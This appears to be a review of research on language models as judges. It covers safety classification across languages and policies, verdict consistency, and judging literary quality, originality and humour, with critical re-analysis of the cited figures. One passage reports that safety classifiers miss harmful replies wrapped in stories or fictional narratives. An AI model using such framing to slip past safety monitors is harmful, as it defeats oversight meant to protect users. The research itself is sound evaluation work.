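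Rewording the advice in English gave similar results. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each reply, and alpha on the safety question ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some changes of verdict in this test are not errors, because some versions were more cautious and others more enthusiastic, and a person might reasonably consider hedged financial advice safer than confident advice.

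Different judges disagreed with each other even more. Alpha across the six judges for whether the advice was safe was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, which is no better than chance. On the violence set, it ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. Much of the disagreement on advice seems to be about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted them.

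Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so these figures measure only consistency and can't show which judge was right. They also ran the judges at default temperature, which usually allows some random variation between runs, and they report no repeated runs of the same text. Some of the apparent effect of language may therefore be noise.

Human verdicts are available for another kind of advice, mental health counseling. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate how harmful a simulated counselor's replies were. Harms included encouraging clients to depend on the counselor and making them doubt their own perceptions. Two experts independently judged 100 dialogues as harmful or not. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one expert 86.8% of the time, with the other 80.0%, and with their shared verdict 77.9%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only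 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34 respectively.

The kappas are a better guide here than Lee and colleagues' description of the result as strong alignment. Their figures imply that the first expert called 82 of 91 usable dialogues harmful, so a judge that called everything harmful would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time, more often than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harm, but it also flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that the first expert considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that the second expert considered harmless.

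The result also depended heavily on the choice of judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the same counselor replies, it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on which model had played the counselor. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences between the counselors, which might explain why agreement varied by counselor but not why the two judges so often disagreed about the same reply.

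### Policies that depart from a judge's training

Developers also need judges to follow different policies for different products. Alloula and colleagues call this steerability and tested it with two altered versions of their policy. One version treated self-harm information as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a harm category as unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support resources was a violation. The researchers used each text's recorded category and severity to work out its correct label under each new policy.

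The 13 judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, although they should have changed more than 15%. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. More accurate judges were not reliably more steerable.

Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it had nothing to do with real harm. Under a policy in which only ball sports were unsafe, they correctly labeled over 95% of a set of texts about sports and school subjects. The main exceptions were two of the safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron. The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual prompts, none of which mentions sports. All of these should have counted as safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% wrong.

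The judges' steerability more than doubled when the researchers replaced the labels "unsafe" and "safe" with 1 and 2 and left the concept of safety out of the prompt. This suggests that the judges could apply the new policies, but that their existing concept of what is unsafe interfered.

Changing more verdicts didn't always make them more accurate. Numbered labels raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by a few points. Under the policy that allowed self-harm information, they raised average balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the stricter policy, they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges assessed replies as well as prompts. The numbered prompt also stated more directly which label each kind of content should get, which may account for some of the improvement.

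New facts seem to change judges' verdicts more readily than new rules do. Explanations of recent slang changed verdicts about twice as often as explanations of regional terms, and verdicts also changed more often on prompts with rarer words. For a new slang term, adding a definition to the prompt may be enough, but adding a new rule may not be.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found much greater flexibility. They gave the judges records of what AI agents had done, such as running code or handling financial tasks, along with either a strict or a lenient version of one policy. The strict version might forbid "any violation", while the lenient one might forbid only "clear and significant violations". Switching to the lenient policy changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 35% of Gemini 3 Flash's, 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 71% of DeepSeek V3.2's. GPT-5.6-sol,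 a larger and more capable model, changed 59%. All but one of the 516 changes across the five judges were from "unsafe" to "safe".

So the policy does affect these judges' verdicts. This result may differ from Alloula and colleagues' partly because a more lenient policy lets a judge relax its standards without changing how it ranks harms, whereas a policy that allows self-harm information but forbids all sexual content requires a different ranking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the earlier experiments also failed to follow a policy that was simply stricter. Weng and colleagues also deliberately included many borderline cases, where a verdict is easier to change.

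The test checks only whether verdicts moved in the right direction, which is easier for a model than changing the right verdicts. DeepSeek V3.2 changed 141 of 200 verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64. If both judged the same cases, at least one of them must have misapplied one of the policies. The evidence therefore supports using judges with a more lenient policy, but a developer who wants to change the rule for one kind of content should test that change separately.

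### Violence and drug use in fiction

Fiction often calls for this kind of change. A publisher of crime novels might want a judge to allow murder and heroin use but block text that would work as instructions. Alloula and colleagues make a similar point about journalism, which may have to describe violence or drug use that a general chatbot's policy restricts. In their two-step account, the scene has the same category and severity under either policy, and only the rule changes. They didn't test a policy for fiction, but their results suggest that some judges would keep flagging violent scenes after the publisher had allowed them.

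To apply the publisher's rule, a judge has to separate shocking language from harmful intent and from usable instructions. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can do this. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B one of these criteria at a time. For the language criterion, the models were told to ignore mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or dominated the text, but they often flagged such words anyway. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those that violated this criterion, but false alarms reduced its overall accuracy to 63%.

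The models also often failed to distinguish harmful intent from harmful instructions. A question about how to kill someone and get away with it expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both criteria. Zhang and colleagues looked at texts that should get different labels under these two criteria. GPT-5.2 got both labels right for 53% of such texts in one dataset and 17% in another. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 47% and 7%.

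GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as how offensive its words were and whether it gave procedural steps, and fixed rules turned the scores into the test's labels. On a sample of 200 texts, these labels matched the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time for language, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels, especially for language and intent.

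This labeling method might be useful for fiction. A model could score how graphic a scene is and label whether it contains working instructions, and an ordinary program could then apply the publisher's rule. The publisher could change its policy by editing the program, without needing the model to call a violent scene safe. The method would still depend on accurate scores and labels, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on stories.

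Making a judge more lenient toward fiction would be risky. HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard all missed more harmful replies when the replies were written as stories, and *GLiGuard* reports that harmful requests inside elaborate fictional narratives are a main source of misses. A judge can therefore be too strict about a murder scene and still miss real instructions in a character's dialogue.

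Sometimes the text alone isn't enough to decide whether it is safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists a bomb threat, written from the perpetrator's point of view, that was originally labeled safe but that a judge with a written policy labeled unsafe. The paper treats the original label as an error, which makes sense if someone could copy the threat and send it. In a thriller, the same words might be ordinary dialogue. A judge would need to know where the text will appear, and the policy would need to explain why that matters.

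### How consistent safety judges are

Judges mostly repeat their safety verdicts when they see the same prompt twice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed between runs at temperature zero, which should remove most random variation. Weng and colleagues tested newer models, which weren't clearly better. The share of verdicts that changed was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.3% for GPT-5.6-sol.

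Judges also change some verdicts when the policy is reworded. Weng and colleagues had three people confirm that each rewrite kept the original meaning, then subtracted the changes that occur when a judge is given the same prompt again. After that subtraction, rewording changed 1.1% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, about 3.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The largest effect of any one kind of rewrite was on Gemini 3 Flash, which changed 10.4% of its verdicts when only the policy's sentence structure changed. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts.

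Weng and colleagues found that switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes in policy. Rewording had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-sol beyond its normal variation, which suggests that stronger models may handle it better, although one model isn't much evidence.

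Replacing one judge with another makes a larger difference. Pairs of the four smaller judges in that study agreed on only 63% to 88% of verdicts for identical cases. It is therefore reasonable to call a single judge consistent on safety when it applies a familiar policy to overt harm, but different judges aren't consistent with one another when the policy leaves room for interpretation. On financial advice, for example, the choice of judge can largely determine the verdict.

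## Judging literary quality and originality

Nobody can write a rule for literary quality that is as usable as a safety rule, such as one that allows murder in a crime novel but forbids working instructions for committing it. The standard has to come from readers, so every test of a model's judgement depends on which readers the researchers asked, what they asked them, and how much those readers agreed.

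### How people judge creative work

A standard method in psychology, set out by Teresa Amabile in 1982, is to have several experts rate the same works independently. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites her work as evidence that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. If they do, they share a standard that a model could learn, even if they can't fully explain it.

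Another approach divides creativity into narrower questions. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, from 1966, score originality, fluency (how many ideas someone produces), flexibility (how varied they are) and elaboration (how much detail they have). In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues turned these into 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) report in *CLIN* that AI-written stories did much worse on these tests than stories by professionals, and that the model judges, now several generations old, agreed only weakly with people on several dimensions.

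Two studies of short Persian literary texts show how much agreement between human judges can depend on the questions they are asked. Both used 200 texts, apparently the same ones, about love, longing, friendship, hope and despair. People wrote half of them and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025), two annotators answered three questions about each text's originality on a five-point scale, including whether it contained a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of about 0.7, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

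In the 2026 study, five annotators each gave a single originality score from 1 to 3. The intraclass correlation for the average of all five was only 0.395, which implies about 0.12 for one annotator. Part of the gap may come from different versions of the coefficient. But people probably agree more easily on whether a text contains a metaphor than on whether it is surprising, so the human ceiling depends on what researchers ask as well as on the texts.

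### Choosing between two competent texts

The better of two texts often also has fewer mistakes, so a judge can pick it without any sense of style. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this shortcut in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, was first released in October 2025 and contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty models wrote the texts, and an automated screen discarded about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

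Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 competent and 3 creative. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. In English, the median score was 3 for the preferred texts and 2 for the others, so a typical pair compares a creative text with a competent one.

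These controls are looser than they sound. If three annotators scored at random on this scale, at least two would still prefer the same text 63% of the time, so most of the filtering must come from the required gap in scores. The preferred English texts also vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so some pairs must differ substantially in length. The benchmark also includes non-literary writing, such as résumés and product manuals.

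Ying and colleagues tested 14 zero-shot judges, 4 sequence classifiers and 3 generative reward models, all released by 2025. The zero-shot judges averaged 53.9% and the classifiers 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the two languages separately and lists each generative reward model, all from the RM-R1 series, individually.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judges (average of 14) | 55.5% | 52.0% |
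| Sequence classifiers (average of 4) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% that the paper reports for generative reward models is one model's score in one language. The other two models scored 57% and 63% in English. Averaged over all three models and both languages, generative reward models scored 64.6%, which is 12 points above the classifiers, compared with the 29 points that the paper reports.

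The tables also appear to contain errors. Two of the classifiers, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying mistake. The top model's 85.9% on English scripts also looks wrong, because nearly all the other scores on those scripts fit a set of 23 pairs, and no number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.9%. The 81.8% result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

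The zero-shot judges' scores also varied widely around their low average. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. The margin of error on 1,200 pairs is under 3 points, so the best judges clearly did better than guessing, even though the paper calls the average indistinguishable from chance. Doubao and Gemini are also among the models that wrote the texts, which may have affected their choices.

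Ying and colleagues stress how much each judge's accuracy varies by genre. Much of that variation could be noise, because some genres have very few test pairs. For example, AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry seems to be 2 correct answers out of 11. Noise is a less likely explanation for the results on English scripts, where 13 of the 14 zero-shot judges scored below 50% and three got only 4 of 23 right. Judges that were guessing would score above 50% about as often as below it, so these judges seem to share a preference that the annotators didn't have. However, a few unusual pairs could also produce this pattern, since every judge was tested on the same pairs.

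Ying and colleagues compare the classifiers' 52.7% with the 95% that reward models achieve on RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasizes safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. They conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. That may be true, but part of the difference probably comes from RewardBench's easier pairs. RewardBench often pairs a good answer with one that has an identifiable fault, while Ying and colleagues deliberately removed texts with faults. Judges agree with people more often when the gap in quality is wide, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench.

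### Newer judges and the order of the texts

Chen and colleagues retested 263 of these pairs in 2026 for their benchmark, LongJudgeBench. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, with and without a rubric in the prompt. They also counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, for example whichever text came first.

A judge that picks the same position both times is right once and wrong once, so those pairs contribute exactly 50% to its accuracy. If a share f of its verdicts follow position, and it always names a winner, then:

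accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f) × accuracy on the other pairs

The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate how often each judge agreed with the annotators when its choice didn't depend on the order.

| Judge | Accuracy | With rubric | Same position picked twice | Estimated accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 64% |
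| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55% |

Similar scores can have different causes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose by position on most pairs, but on the rest it agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time. Those pairs were probably easier, so the figure doesn't show how well it would do on all pairs without position bias. Kimi-K2.6 rarely chose by position, but it agreed with the annotators on only 57% of the other pairs. Its preferences are mostly stable but often differ from the annotators'. Showing each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts would help with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but hardly at all with Kimi-K2.6.

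Rubrics raised average accuracy from 57.7% to just 57.8%, and only GPT-5.2 gained more than one percentage point. But on one set of research reports in the same benchmark, rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%.

General ability didn't predict success either. GPT-5.2 scored 11 points below Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, on these pairs. Neither benchmark includes the strongest models of late 2026, so judges may have improved since.

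### Stories ranked by readers' votes

Judges have done better on stories that people wrote for other people. Fein and colleagues paired stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to prompts with short fiction, and counted the one with more upvotes as better. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes. The winner needed a clear lead and had to be the newer story, so that its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect votes. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 test pairs, all from 2023 or later, and 43,827 older pairs for training.

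Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best zero-shot judge, choosing the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models scored 70% or 71%, and the smallest models scored 58% to 60%. A sequence classifier with only 8 billion parameters, trained on the older pairs, reached 78%.

Upvotes measure what the forum's readers enjoy, which only partly overlaps with literary quality. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. One prompt asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning reply, a singer bows to applause, then opens the microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. The losing reply was a grim scene in which Satan kills God in an asylum. Many losing stories seemed dry or confusing, but few had bad grammar.

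The high scores for zero-shot judges may partly reflect knowledge of Reddit. The researchers wrote six prompts, three of which asked the judge to predict upvotes, and kept whichever worked best for each family of models. The stories may also be easier to tell apart. Different people wrote them, with different ideas and levels of skill, whereas every text in WritingPreferenceBench comes from a model and has passed a check for errors.

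Results with AI-written stories fit this second explanation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained classifier picked the best and worst of each set. Forty-six online participants then compared the two and chose the one it had picked as best 56.4% of the time.

Fein and colleagues regard this as confirmation that their classifier works on new stories, but it is weak confirmation, because the best and worst of 64 should be much easier to tell apart than two stories chosen at random. On the other hand, the participants may have disagreed with each other, in which case even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%. Other tests still suggest that the classifier transfers poorly. On five writing benchmarks from other researchers, mostly made up of edited or AI-written text, it scored 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%. A developer who wants a judge for AI-written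 fiction would therefore need human verdicts on AI-written fiction, even if they already had tens of thousands of verdicts on human stories.

### Whether judges should reason first

Ying and colleagues conclude that a model may need to reason before it decides if it is to judge writing well. But Fein and colleagues got better results without an explanation step when they trained two kinds of generative reward model on the same story pairs. The best model that output only the letter of the better story reached about 78% accuracy, while those that wrote an explanation first reached 72%, or 74% at the largest size.

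Only Fein and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of reasoning. The reward models in *Beyond Correctness* also differ in their underlying language models, and probably in their training data. All three RM-R1 models reason first, yet their English scores range from 57% to 82%, so something else must matter a great deal. The paper's results for zero-shot judges don't support its conclusion either, since the correlation between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy was only 0.08. In the retest by Chen and colleagues, turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its accuracy by 2 points, within the margin of error.

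The loss of accuracy in Fein and colleagues' experiment may come from training on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with Reddit's readers only 70% of the time as a zero-shot judge. A model that learns to argue like GPT-4.1 may also learn to judge like it, which would explain the score of 72%. Training that rewarded any explanation leading to the readers' choice wouldn't have this limit.

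The results may also depend on how the human judgements were made. Ying and colleagues' annotators had eight hours of training and scored texts against written descriptions of each level. Explanations might capture such judgements better than thousands of quick votes on a forum. However, just giving a model a rubric didn't help in the retest, so it may have to learn from examples how annotators apply one.

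Across the two papers, training on human choices about the same kind of text has a more consistent benefit for judging fiction than reasoning does. The papers don't show that reasoning is generally good or bad for the task.

### Strict scores and sensible rankings

Judges that score one text at a time can also fail by giving nearly every text the same verdict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge they tried, to score 300 plot summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Half of the plots were written by people and half by models. The researchers counted every human plot as creative and every AI plot as uncreative. They counted the judge's verdict as "creative" only if it gave a plot at least 4 for both logic and originality.

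Three plots passed, all written by people. The judge therefore matched the labels on 153 of 300 plots (51%), which Lu and colleagues describe as close to random guessing.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to be a better judge than that when its average scores are compared. It gave human plots an average of 2.69 and AI plots 2.02. Given the reported spread, and assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about 76% of the time, and a cut-off near 2.4 would have classified about 70% of the plots correctly as human or AI. The model scored very strictly but could still rank the plots. A developer could use it reasonably well to select the better half of a set, but accepting only plots that scored 4 or more would reject almost all of them.

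Authorship is a crude label for creativity, since a model can write a more inventive plot than a person. Lu and colleagues checked their labels by having graduate students choose the more creative example in 30 pairs from each of three datasets. The students matched the labels 73% of the time, so the judge's estimated 76% may be about as good as these labels allow. Not every judge favours human writing, and GPT-4o tended to score AI-written Persian texts higher than human-written ones.

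The judges were less consistent than the safety judges that researchers have tested. When Lu and colleagues ran the same judge three times on the same item, its evaluations were consistent only 40% of the time. They also had judges assess whether solutions to practical problems were creative. Asking whether a solution was unconventional instead of conventional produced contradictory verdicts for about 20% of solutions. In tests by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant and by Weng and colleagues, repeated runs changed at most 7% of safety verdicts. The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues used default settings, which usually allow some randomness, and because a score on a scale has more ways to change than a yes-or-no verdict.

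### Which qualities judges recognize

The 2025 Persian study has some of the best published results for model judges of literary writing. Tourajmehr and colleagues compared scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the average scores of their two annotators. On the originality of human-written texts, the intraclass correlation with that average was 0.65 for Claude and 0.64 for GPT-4o, close to the 0.67 between the two annotators. However, matching an average is easier than matching one person's scores.

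Agreement was lower elsewhere. On the originality of AI-written texts, Claude's agreement with the annotators was 0.46 and GPT-4o's was 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.70. The study redefined fluency as correct and natural Persian. On the fluency of human texts, GPT-4o scored −0.26, so it tended to disagree with the annotators. Claude scored 0.39, close to the annotators' 0.42.

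The 2026 study, by Modarres and colleagues, had less favorable results. It tested seven judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on six qualities. The table gives the average rank correlation (ρ) between the judges and the five annotators across human and AI texts combined. The last column gives an estimate of the human ceiling, calculated as the square root of the annotators' reliability.

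| Quality | Average judge–human ρ | Reliability of the human average | Approximate ceiling for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Elaboration | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Overall creativity | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The judges' correlation of 0.40 on originality is better than it looks, because disagreement among the human annotators limits the achievable correlation to 0.63. Such disagreement can't explain why the judges' correlation on attractiveness was close to zero, since the annotators were about as reliable on attractiveness as on originality.

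The researchers tried to improve the judges by adding examples with human scores, combining the votes of three models, and having models discuss their scores before revising them. None of these methods consistently beat the best single judge. That makes sense if the judges share the same weakness, because combining their votes wouldn't correct it.

The models' rankings of the texts changed considerably when the researchers paraphrased their questions. Claude's rankings before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.36 for elaboration and 0.33 for number of ideas. DeepSeek-V3's rankings for originality were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.64.

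Counting the distinct words in each text, excluding common words such as "the", worked better than the model judges for elaboration. The count had a correlation of 0.67 with the annotators' scores, not far below the ceiling of 0.75, and it was significantly better than Claude on the human texts. A developer may not need a model judge for a quality that shows directly in the vocabulary. No comparable count is available for emotion or attractiveness, the qualities on which the judges did worst.

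The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. In the 2025 study, the score for each dimension averaged three questions, some about features a reader can check, such as literary devices. The 2026 study used a single score from 1 to 3 to rate whether a text felt surprising or beautiful. The studies also measured agreement differently, so 0.65 and 0.40 aren't directly comparable.

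### The originality of research ideas

Originality also matters in science, where a judge can compare an idea with published work. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, used GPT-5.1 to decide which of two research proposals was more original. To check its judgments, they had two experienced researchers compare 33 pairs of proposals. GPT-5.1 agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 87% of the time.

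This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The 72% comes from 60 expert judgments and has a margin of error of about 11 points. The 87% comes from the experts agreeing on 13 of the 15 pairs they both judged. With so few pairs, the true gap between the two rates could be much larger or close to zero. If each side won about half the time, GPT-5.1's agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.44, compared with 0.77 between the experts.

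Lu and colleagues found much weaker agreement on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When models scored how much each paper contributed to its field, the highest correlation with reviewers' scores was 0.23. Conference reviewers often disagree with each other, which would lower any judge's correlation with them. The task was also harder in some ways because the models had to score each paper separately on a short scale instead of choosing between two papers.

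GPT-5.1 also had help from its prompt, which included the closest published paper a search had found for each proposal and an instruction to penalize ideas very similar to it. This made the task partly a comparison between documents, which models can do without much taste. A publisher could run a similar search to check whether a novel's plot closely resembles an existing one, but it would still need readers to judge whether the new plot is any good.

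## Judging jokes

Whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it, what they already know and whether the punchline surprises them. A search can't settle that, though it can turn up an earlier version of a plot or a research idea. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a funny line. The prompt was to tear up a coupon and say something, and one popular answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" To get the joke, the listener has to work out that a funeral home is handing out coupons for a return visit and know why that is in bad taste. The line will just seem odd to anyone who misses the connection, and it won't surprise people who already know the joke.

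### How much people agree about jokes

People tend to agree on which of two jokes is funnier when one is much better, but they agree much less when both are decent. The New Yorker runs a weekly contest in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon and the public votes on them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, had five experts, including cartoonists and editors, pick the funnier of two captions. When one caption had come first in the vote and the other about 1,000th, the experts picked the higher-ranked one 78% of the time on average. When the captions ranked about 30th and 300th, they picked the higher-ranked one 62% of the time.

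Agreement was lower still in *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026). Three people compared 60 pairs of AI-written jokes, and all three picked the same joke in 31.7% of pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have done so 25% of the time. The 31.7% figure implies that, on average, two of them agreed on about 54% of pairs. Ajayi and Mitra chose these three from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with each other on a trial set, so other people might have agreed even less.

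Such low agreement between people limits how often a judge can match any one of them. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair of jokes, their agreement would be about this low, and a judge that always picked the more popular joke would match a given person only 65% of the time.

Even so, people's tastes overlap. Sakabe and colleagues selected oogiri answers from two Japanese websites, taking those with the most votes, an average number and the fewest. Four new raters scored each answer from 0 (not funny at all) to 4 (extremely funny). The most popular answers averaged 2.56, the middle group 1.91 and the least popular 1.23, so the website votes predicted the new raters' scores.

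People may also agree on a quality of a joke that is hard to put into words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists "comic voice" among the concepts that one model struggles to convey to another. It reports that people agree moderately or well on 76% of such concepts.

### Picking the funniest of ten cards

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges on Cards Against Humanity, a party game known for crude humor. A black card has a sentence with a blank, and players fill the blank with a punchline from a white card. The researchers used logs from an online version in which a player sees one black card and ten white cards and picks the funniest white card. They sampled 4,947 rounds, leaving out any that took the player less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes.

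Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 played the same rounds between January and March 2026. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different order each time. The prompt allowed profanity and limited the answer to the chosen card, with no reasoning. The last column of the table corrects the match rates for chance, as kappa does, assuming that a random pick would match one time in ten.

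| Comparison | Same card | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice and the player | 10% | 0 |
| A model and the player | 13–18% | 0.03–0.09 |
| The generally most popular card and the player | 19% | 0.10 |
| Two different models | 21–45% | 0.13–0.39 |
| A model and itself after reshuffling | 50–63% | 0.44–0.59 |

Always choosing the white card with the best overall record worked slightly better than any of the language models, even though this method ignores the black card. But the records came from 84,110 other rounds, so they provided information about this audience that the language models lacked. A conventional machine-learning model trained on the same rounds, with both cards as input, reached only 20%.

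Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models have partly converged on a sense of humor that differs from people's. The match rates alone can't show this, because each round records only one player's choice, so we don't know how often a second player would pick the same card. Suppose 20% of players would pick the most popular card in each round and the rest would split evenly among the other nine. Two players would then agree only 11% of the time, and no judge could match players more than 20% of the time, so a model at 18% would be close to the best possible score. If most players would pick the same card, 18% would be a very poor result.

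The kinds of cards the models chose are better evidence of a difference in taste. Cards about bodies and bodily functions made up 31% to 40% of the choices of Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, compared with 21% for players. Sexual cards made up 29% to 38% of these models' choices, compared with 24% for players. Sexual cards made up 15% of GPT-5.2's choices, and it chose more cards about miscellaneous objects than players did. All five models chose about half as many cards on politics and society as players did, and even fewer on identity. Disagreement among players can't easily explain this, because the models also chose cards on politics and society and on identity less often than those cards came up.

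The researchers suggest that safety training discourages models from picking the offensive jokes that players enjoy. That could explain why the models avoided politics and identity, but not why four of them picked more sexual jokes than the players did. The models rarely refused outright. Only Gemini regularly failed to pick a card, in 2.8% of its attempts.

All five models also favored some positions in the list. Grok leaned toward the last card, Claude toward early ones and DeepSeek toward the third. With nearly 10,000 choices per model, even a mild preference is statistically significant. DeepSeek's preference was by far the strongest, and the reported test statistic implies that it chose the third card at most about 23% of the time, compared with 10% for an unbiased judge.

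Shared preferences for certain topics could increase the agreement between models. Fettach and colleagues say that position and topic together explain a substantial share of it, but position can't contribute, because they compared one model's choice from the first ordering with another model's choice from the second. Two models that both favoured the third position would usually pick different punchlines, which would lower their agreement. A simple statistical model using only the positions and topics of the white cards predicted 36% of Grok's choices, but only 17% of GPT-5.2's.

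A model with low average agreement could still match the taste of one group, such as young men or Americans. The researchers compared match rates by gender, race, politics, country and other attributes for the 824 players they could identify. They found no large differences, but the groups were too small to rule out modest ones.

### Irrelevant answers and AI-written jokes

A player's choice among ten cards doesn't show how funny the other nine were. In the oogiri study, people and models rated every answer separately. Sakabe and colleagues used 200 prompts, half of them images, with eight answers to each. Three were human answers with different numbers of votes, three were jokes by different models, and one was a deliberately serious answer by GPT-4.1. The last was a popular human answer to a different prompt, so it usually made no sense.

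GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the answers using the same instructions as the human raters. The table shows average funniness on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
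| Human, from another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Joke by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
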